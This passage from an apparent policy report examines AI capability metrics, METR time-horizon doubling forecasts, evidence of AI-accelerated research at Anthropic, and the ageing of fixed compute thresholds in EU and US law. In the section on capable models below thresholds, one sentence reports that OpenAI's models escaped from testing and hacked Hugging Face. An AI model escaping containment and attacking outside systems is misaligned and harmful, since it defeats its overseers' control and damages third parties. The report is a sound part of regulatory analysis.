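Regulators also want to know whether cheaper models are catching up with the leading ones. If they are, a rule that covers only a few large developers will soon miss many capable models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer can depend entirely on the choice of metric.

They compare a developer that spends exponentially more on training each year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the big spender. Suppose that it is multiplied by b each year for the big spender and by a smaller number a for the other, and that both start from C0. If P is the performance that a given amount of effective compute buys, the gap after t years is

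gap = P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0)

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" otherwise. The name "meek" comes from the biblical promise that the meek will inherit the earth. They prove that every metric with a maximum is meek, as long as more compute never lowers performance. Both developers' scores keep rising towards the same limit, so the difference between them disappears.

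A metric without a maximum can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. If its growth is fairly regular, it must be slower than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A metric that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as the ECI roughly does, is mighty. The gap on such a metric widens by the same number of points each year.

In an invented example, the leading model and a cheaper one both start with a horizon of one hour. The leading model's horizon grows eight-fold a year, and the cheaper model's grows three-fold. For both models, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

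| Year | Leading horizon | Cheaper horizon | Leading success on one-hour tasks | Cheaper success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 8 hours | 3 hours | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 64 hours | 9 hours | 98.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 512 hours | 27 hours | 99.8% | 96.4% |

The leading model's time horizon is 2.7 times as long as the cheaper model's after one year and 19 times as long after three. Over the same period, its lead in success rate shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 3. But those same success rates imply a widening gap in relative failure rates, with the cheaper model failing just over twice as often as the leading one after one year and 18 times as often after three.

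Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers for whom these metrics matter differently. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to delegate the longest possible task with a tolerable risk of error, and keeps benefiting from the most expensive model.

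The same choice arises when measuring harm. The share of test cases in which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, but the damage from each instance of misbehaviour may grow as models become more powerful. If misbehaviour becomes half as frequent each year while the average damage triples, expected harm rises by 50% a year even as the test results improve.

These metrics can lead to opposite policies. If a dangerous skill has a natural maximum, such as knowing all the steps of a fixed procedure, many developers will eventually reach it. Fogelson and colleagues note that regulators might then need compliance from many actors, or controls on the hardware. If more skill always brings more danger, the greatest risk stays with a few wealthy developers, whom regulators can supervise directly.

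The mathematical result applies to the long run, which may be too far off to matter for a particular law. In the example, the lead in success rates grew from zero to 14 points before it shrank, so a legislature that measured it only during the first year would have concluded that cheaper models were falling behind for good.

### What a doubling claim should state

Before a legislature or regulator bases a rule on a doubling time, it should ask for seven pieces of information:

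- The quantity and its unit, such as hours of human time or FLOP. "Capability" has no unit.
- The tasks, including where their human times came from and whether a program or a person judged the results.
- The success level, since a trend at 50% may not hold at higher reliability.
- The period. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about three-fold a year before 2024 and ten-fold since, which over two years is the difference between 9-fold and 100-fold.
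- The models included. A trend through record-setting models describes the frontier, and the models that most people use may follow a different one.
- The uncertainty of both the level and the speed. The interval that Cotra quotes for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months each.
- Who made the measurement, and what they were free to publish.

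Even an independent evaluator may not be able to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research work has a different weakness, since it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

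METR's estimate for the period since 2023 can be stated in two sentences that meet all seven requirements. METR found that, for frontier models released from 2023 to late 2025, the length of tasks with a predicted 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans, doubled about every 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. It used 228 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, scored them automatically, and took human times from paid professionals where it could and used estimates for the rest.

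## How far ahead can a doubling trend be trusted?

METR's doubling time of 131 days describes models released up to late 2025. Anyone who applies it to 2027 or 2028 is also assuming that the pace will stay the same, and past data can support that assumption only for a limited time.

### Three curves through the same points

If the doubling time is constant, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. On an S-curve, growth looks exponential at first but later slows and levels off at a ceiling. The most common S-curve is the logistic:

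horizon = ceiling / (1 + A × e^(−kt))

Here t is time, k sets the speed of early growth, and A depends on the starting level. The horizon gains the most hours per month at the turning point, where it is half the ceiling.

Suppose the best models have a horizon of one hour at the start, a little under three hours after six months, and eight hours after a year. Three curves fit these invented measurements: one that doubles every four months, an S-curve that levels off at 100 hours, and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

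| Month | S-curve | Constant doubling time | Shortening doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2.9 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 18 | 20 hours | 23 hours | 31 hours |
| 24 | 43 hours | 64 hours | 170 hours |
| 36 | 87 hours | 512 hours | 62,000 hours |

In month 6 the curves are about 16 minutes apart. Real measurements are much less precise than that. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours. The highest forecast is only 1.5 times the lowest six months after the last measurement, but it is four times the lowest after a year and about 700 times after two years.

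Early points are very weak evidence of where a trend will level off. The logistic curve through the three points levels off at about 970 hours if the middle measurement is 2 hours 50 minutes, but at 33 hours if it is 3 hours. METR gives this as a reason not to fit such curves, since small differences in the data yield "wildly different asymptotes" (an asymptote is the level that a curve approaches). On the accelerating curve, doublings become so short that the horizon is infinite after 44 months. Something has to slow the growth before then, but the early points don't show when.

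The trend's shape also depends on the unit. Models whose ability rose steadily would have passed quickly through the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so a chart of their horizons would have shown a burst of acceleration.

### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data supports a plateau about as well as it supports exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing. METR had reported that an S-curve would reach that point only far in the future.

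Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself. On that scale, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts as 12 minutes, while a 100% error on a one-minute horizon counts as only one minute. The newest few models therefore largely determine the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

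They also proposed a model with two parts. Base ability is what a language model can do without reasoning at length, and reasoning multiplies it:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. In the fitted version, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's projection until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

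### How the S-curves have done since

The simple S-curve was wrong almost at once. Its ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. According to tdo, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes (o3) and 1 hour 50 minutes (Grok 4), which puts the ceiling at roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite. In February 2026, even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours.

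The two-part model allows for more growth, but probably not enough to match METR's recent estimates. Extending GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at METR's original seven-month doubling time gives about 6 hours in June 2026. In the two-part model, base ability has levelled off by then and reasoning can at most double, so the ceiling is about 12 hours. In November, METR's estimate for recent models was about a working week, or 40 hours. That estimate comes from a new task suite, but when METR last changed suites, the largest reduction it mentioned in any model's estimate was 57%. A reduction of that size would leave about 17 hours, which is still above the ceiling.

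Ge and colleagues' broader argument still holds, and they did not intend to make a precise forecast. They prove that a product of several S-curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology matures, and finally levels off. Suppose that four technologies contribute equally and that capability doubles every three months while all of them are growing. The doubling time rises to four months when one has matured, six months when two have, and twelve months when three have.

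On this account, doubling times should lengthen before a plateau unless a new breakthrough arrives in time. They haven't lengthened so far. Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's newest estimate, compared with 4.3 months for the period since 2023. But as Ge and colleagues point out, we can't tell from curve-fitting whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come.

### METR's evidence of acceleration

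AI that helps with AI research could shorten doubling times, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that this has begun. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not test the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

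METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

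If progress doubled in speed across the whole frontier, the horizon's doubling time would fall from about four months to two. METR's figure for public models is 3.6 months, much closer to four than to two. The faster pace may so far be confined to Anthropic, and partly to models it hasn't released.

One fast-growing developer can raise the growth rate of a whole field. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in revenue. Leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, growing ten-fold a year, became a larger part of the total. Similarly, if one developer's models keep improving faster than the rest, the frontier of AI capability will eventually advance at that developer's pace.

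A single jump could explain some of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and found that the data also fits this jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This matters for forecasting because a jump brings every later date forward by the same number of months, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

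### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but says this judgement is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks that factors other than AI contributed substantially to it in late 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny, outsiders can't check this reasoning because the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In one interview quoted by dprkay, a researcher's preferred explanation for the speed-up is a factor unrelated to AI, but the factor itself is redacted. METR reports that Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

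The gap between public and private information has already mattered once. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

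### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be helping researchers improve methods about two to three times as fast as before. Methods have to speed up by more than the overall pace because progress also depends on training compute, whose growth has not sped up. For example, if compute grows five-fold each year and efficiency used to grow ten-fold each year, efficiency has to improve 2.7 times as fast for effective compute to grow at twice the old rate.

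Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter equally:

speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays on its previous trend, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the rough estimate to ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, though METR treats this as very loose evidence.

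If better models speed up researchers further, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, and growth is faster than exponential. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Her estimate depends heavily on the assumption that methods speed up with the square root of labour, an exponent of 0.5. If the exponent were 0.25, a ten-fold increase in labour would speed up methods only 1.8 times.

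*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) accepts that the recent speed-up rules out the strongest versions of the compute objection, which say that faster research labour achieves little unless compute also speeds up. But Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, particularly if the best new methods work only in larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

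Part of the gain may also be temporary. Davidson attributes some of it to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without extra research effort. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training run's compute, a developer can double that amount six times while total compute rises only 1.6-fold. Another six doublings would multiply the total by 26. According to dprkay, reinforcement learning's share of compute is already very high and may be impossible to double again. Newsroom America says reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, so the work that remains for humans may be the hardest to automate this way.

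Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the acceleration doesn't compound. A forecaster who doubts that it will compound should therefore still allow for shorter doubling times.

### How past forecasts have done

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. One reason was that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

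Compared with METR's November estimate of about 40 hours, the January median was too low by about three months of progress, and the March guess was too high by about five. The new task suite makes this comparison rough, and METR could still measure a better model before the end of the year. But the March revision relied heavily on one very imprecise measurement and seems to have raised the forecast too much.

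The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, overestimated progress on the same kind of measure. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that its faster-than-exponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 55 minutes. The forecast was 4.4 times too high, or about nine months early at METR's pace since 2023. Another commenter noted in August 2025 that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of that month. The best score had risen only from about 64% to 75%.

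Forecasters have instead underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that the doubling METR found is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. An earlier post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, put the speed-up of Anthropic's staff at only about 1.55 times. *AI 2027* therefore predicted faster growth in time horizons than has occurred but a slower speed-up in research, so its record on one isn't much of a guide to its accuracy on the other.

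### How many months ahead?

The three horizon forecasts looked 8 to 11 months ahead and missed by factors of about 1.7 to 4.4. Three cases can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that a range whose top is less than four times its bottom would be overconfident at that distance. For any two plausible doubling times, the range becomes that wide after

months = 2 / (1/shorter doubling time − 1/longer doubling time)

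because a four-fold difference is two doublings.

| Evidence | Doubling times it allows | Months until the range is four-fold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2023, if the pace stays constant | 3.5 to 5.3 months | 21 |
| METR's trends from different starting years | 2.9 to 6.4 months | 11 |
| METR's range for Anthropic, applied to a four-month doubling time | 1.3 to 3.1 months | 5 |

The 21-month limit assumes a constant pace, which is in doubt, so 11 months is a safer limit for an ordinary forecast. The Anthropic evidence supports numerical forecasts only about five months ahead. The S-curve evidence is a reason to include a slowdown as a possibility, but not to predict a date for it. Ge and colleagues' two-part model stayed close to METR's projection for about seven months after the last AI model in their data, so the choice between the two curves made little difference over that period.

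Hours may stop being a useful unit even sooner. Foxphilip's doubts about time horizons concern tasks of about a year, but Cotra says agents might be able to divide up projects of any size once they consistently complete 80-hour tasks. A 50% time horizon of 80 hours is one doubling away, though an agent with that horizon would still fail about half of such tasks. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large team of humans would need.

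A forecast should state its starting measurement, its date, its range and what would make it wrong. Starting from a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's software tasks in November 2026, METR's trends imply a horizon of 145 to 690 hours by November 2027, with a central estimate of 280. If doubling times fell to two months across frontier models, the horizon would reach about 2,600 hours, and if growth levelled off, it could stay below 145.

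## What happens to a fixed legal threshold when the thing it measures keeps doubling?

Laws that apply only to the most powerful machines or AI models usually pick them out with a number, which stays the same until someone changes it. If the quantity behind the number keeps doubling, a short formula gives the time until the frontier reaches it:

time until the frontier reaches the threshold = T × log2(m)

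If a legal threshold is set at ten times today's frontier, the frontier will reach it after about 3.3 doublings. That takes 20 months if the doubling time is six months, and 17 months if it is 5.2 months, the estimated doubling time for the training compute of frontier language models.

Each further tenfold increase in the margin adds only another 17 months. To last five years, a threshold would have to start at about 3,000 times the frontier, and for most of that time it would apply to nobody. The formula also works for developers behind the frontier. A developer that uses a tenth of the leader's compute, and increases it equally fast, reaches any threshold 17 months after the leader.

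### US export controls on fast computers

The US government had this problem with computers in the 1990s. Exporters needed a licence to sell fast machines to many countries, because buyers could use them to design weapons or simulate nuclear tests. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, give the history of the limits:

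| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Exports that needed a licence above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | All |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in the same group |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in the same group |
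| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

Dates from 1999 onwards are announcement dates. Over ten years the limit rose almost a thousand-fold, doubling about once a year, although the later limits covered fewer countries. It stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in five increases over two and a half years.

Congress had slowed increases in the threshold. Under a defence law for the 1998 fiscal year, exporters had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the riskier countries. The president could raise that level, but the change took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress in writing. An increase announced in February 2000 took effect on 14 August, and the administration announced the next round 16 days later. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The increase that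 President Bush announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March.

### What the increases followed

New hardware seems to have mattered most. The 2002 increase in the limit reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. One Itanium ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them ran at 190,000, which became the new limit.

Computer companies also pressed for higher limits, arguing that foreign rivals would sell comparable machines, and the executive branch justified its increases in much the same way. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of faster hardware, because each new mass-market chip made the old limit harder to enforce and more costly for American firms.

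Security analysis had much less influence. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly criticised the increases. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its conclusion that fast computers were uncontrollable and that did not assess how countries of concern could use them. GAO's testimony in *Export Controls* (2000) said that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar complaint about the increase to 190,000, for which the administration's justification had focused on how easily buyers could get such machines.

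By then the limits had failed, because they covered more and more ordinary computers and missed powerful systems. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit many of them would have needed a licence for sale to China. In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* called the controls "ineffective" because a buyer could exceed the limit by linking many slower computers, none of which needed a licence.

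Slower machines could still be used to design weapons after the limit rose, but it had become harder to stop anyone from getting one. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, and a machine of that speed was as useful for designing a fighter in 2002 as it had been in 1992.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), following an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The president told Congress that the new formula better distinguished special-order supercomputers from ordinary commercial systems, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*. But the limit still went out of date. In December 2009 the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it, and the president's report on the change reached Congress 14 months later, according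 to a rule reprinted by Visual Compliance.

### The AI thresholds

AI laws measure the total operations used to train a model, not the speed of the machine. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains.

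California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most of SB 53's duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The EU and California both set their thresholds below the amount of compute that frontier models had already used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and came out seven months before California passed its law in September 2025. The formula can therefore predict only when developers behind the frontier will reach either threshold.

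Even at the frontier, the formula gives only a rough date. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which was one doubling, or about five months, short of 10^26. The first model on Epoch AI's list to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, about 14 months later, and it exceeded the threshold by a factor of 4.6. The formula gives the date when a smooth trend line would cross the threshold, but training compute at the frontier grows in jumps.

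### How many models exceed them

Public counts lag well behind model releases. Epoch AI's list runs only to mid-2025. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that Epoch AI thinks are probably below that level, though it can't rule them out.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. It projects the world's total AI computing power, assumes that developers will use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divides this share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives its median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of counts are cumulative, and the last covers only models released that year.

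| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. Their forecast for the 10^25 threshold was also accurate early on. Its median was 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 was close to the midpoint.

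Forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP now look too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, or about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. In October 2025, outside analysts still put only a few models above it, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. The models below the threshold include some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

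The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One commenter replied that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above 10^26. But Anthropic is one of the few companies that could train many models of this size, so if most of its models are below 10^26, the true count is probably closer to the bottom of the forecast ranges than to 24 or 30.

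The disclosure also shows how far a single developer can depart from a trend. Extrapolating from Gemini 1.0 Ultra with a 5.2-month doubling time gives about 6 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest model of December 2026, at least 60 times as much as most of the year's Claude models took.

Outsiders could easily have missed this. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a developer's methods are unusually efficient, its models score well for the compute they used, and the estimate comes out too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, may be too high for this reason.

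### Ordinary models above the line

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows even if the number near the frontier does not. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. As the frontier moves up, models further behind it also cross the threshold. Their median estimate of the number of models above 10^25 rises by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028.

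Many models above a fixed threshold will have ordinary abilities. The first version of GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold, but Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon about 90 times as long. A regulator that gives every model above the threshold the same attention will spend more and more of its time on models like GPT-4.

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. The yearly number of models above it would stay almost constant, as the table shows, but a single large training run could exempt other companies' models from regulation. Grok-3 would have raised the threshold from about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^25. That is above Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so both would have been exempted even though they were no safer than before.

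Kumar and Manning note that whether a moving threshold makes sense depends on the danger. A model's distance from the frontier matters if the model is dangerous because it is ahead of everything defenders have. But like the F-22's Cray, a model that is dangerous because it can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear.

### Capable models below the line

Better training methods cause the opposite failure. If training efficiency grows threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take only 10^25 about 25 months later. At Ho's best guess of tenfold growth a year, this drop would take 12 months. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns of the same problem but assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, in which case the drop would take almost four and a half years.

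This failure has already had consequences. In 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because the rules rely on the 10^26 threshold.

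Compute can also be a poor guide to how well a developer has secured a model. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's models were below the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two failures call for opposite corrections. A threshold has to rise tenfold every 17 months to stay at the same distance from the largest training runs, but fall tenfold every 12 to 25 months to stay at the same level of ability. People have proposed both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers in the United States. No single number can meet both goals for long, so a legislature has to decide which failure it considers worse.

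### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Compute is easy to calculate, correlates with capability, and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. Supporters of compute thresholds don't claim that it measures danger precisely.

Training compute can also be estimated before a model exists, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it usually knows in advance whether the model will pass a threshold. The EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires a developer to notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold.

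If a threshold serves only as a filter and picks out too many models, regulators can take some time to examine them and excuse the harmless ones, but they won't examine a dangerous model that the filter misses. Such a threshold should therefore be low, and the duties it triggers on its own should be light.

Lower thresholds have drawbacks too. When a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold circulated in October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His worry is reasonable, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably above that threshold and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups, but also a small company with a dangerous model.

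A filter also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report or to detect whether they have avoided a threshold. One way to avoid it is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The smaller model may then gain much of the larger one's ability with far less compute of its own. Buyers in the 1990s could similarly get a supercomputer's power from machines that needed no licence.

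Some developers are considering voluntary limits based on other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss falls when a developer finds better pretraining methods. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to write code or solve scientific problems.

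## Which review cycles are already in force?

If fixed thresholds soon become unsuitable, it matters who can change them and what prompts a review. Some rules are reviewed on a set date, some after a particular event, and some when an authority chooses. After a review, some authorities can change the rule themselves, while others can only make recommendations to a legislature.

### The EU threshold has no review date

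The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the Commission's *Article 51* page, it must do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. But the article sets no interval or deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary.

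The article gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Act's definition of systemic risk is also a reason to raise it. As the European Commission explains, the definition covers risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the first version of GPT-4 no longer has such capabilities.

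If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission can designate it individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This reduces the harm from setting the threshold too high.

To change the threshold itself, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given to it by the legislature. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, sets out the current procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The change takes effect sooner only if both tell the Commission that they won't object. At a doubling time of 5.2 months, the training compute of frontier language models grows about 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six, not counting growth while the Commission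 drafts the change.

The power to amend the threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the five years end. Either can revoke it at any time.

By late July 2026, almost two years after receiving this power, the Commission had not used it to change the threshold, although the pressure to do so had been public for at least a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption that their models pose systemic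 risk. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The Commission has reasons to hesitate before changing the threshold, since companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and a higher threshold would release some developers from their duties. But with no deadline, it can postpone the decision indefinitely and not have to defend the current number.

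### Dated reviews in the AI Act

The Act does set dates for other reviews, as the European Commission's *Article 112* page shows:

| Deadline | Repeats | Subject |
|---|---|---|
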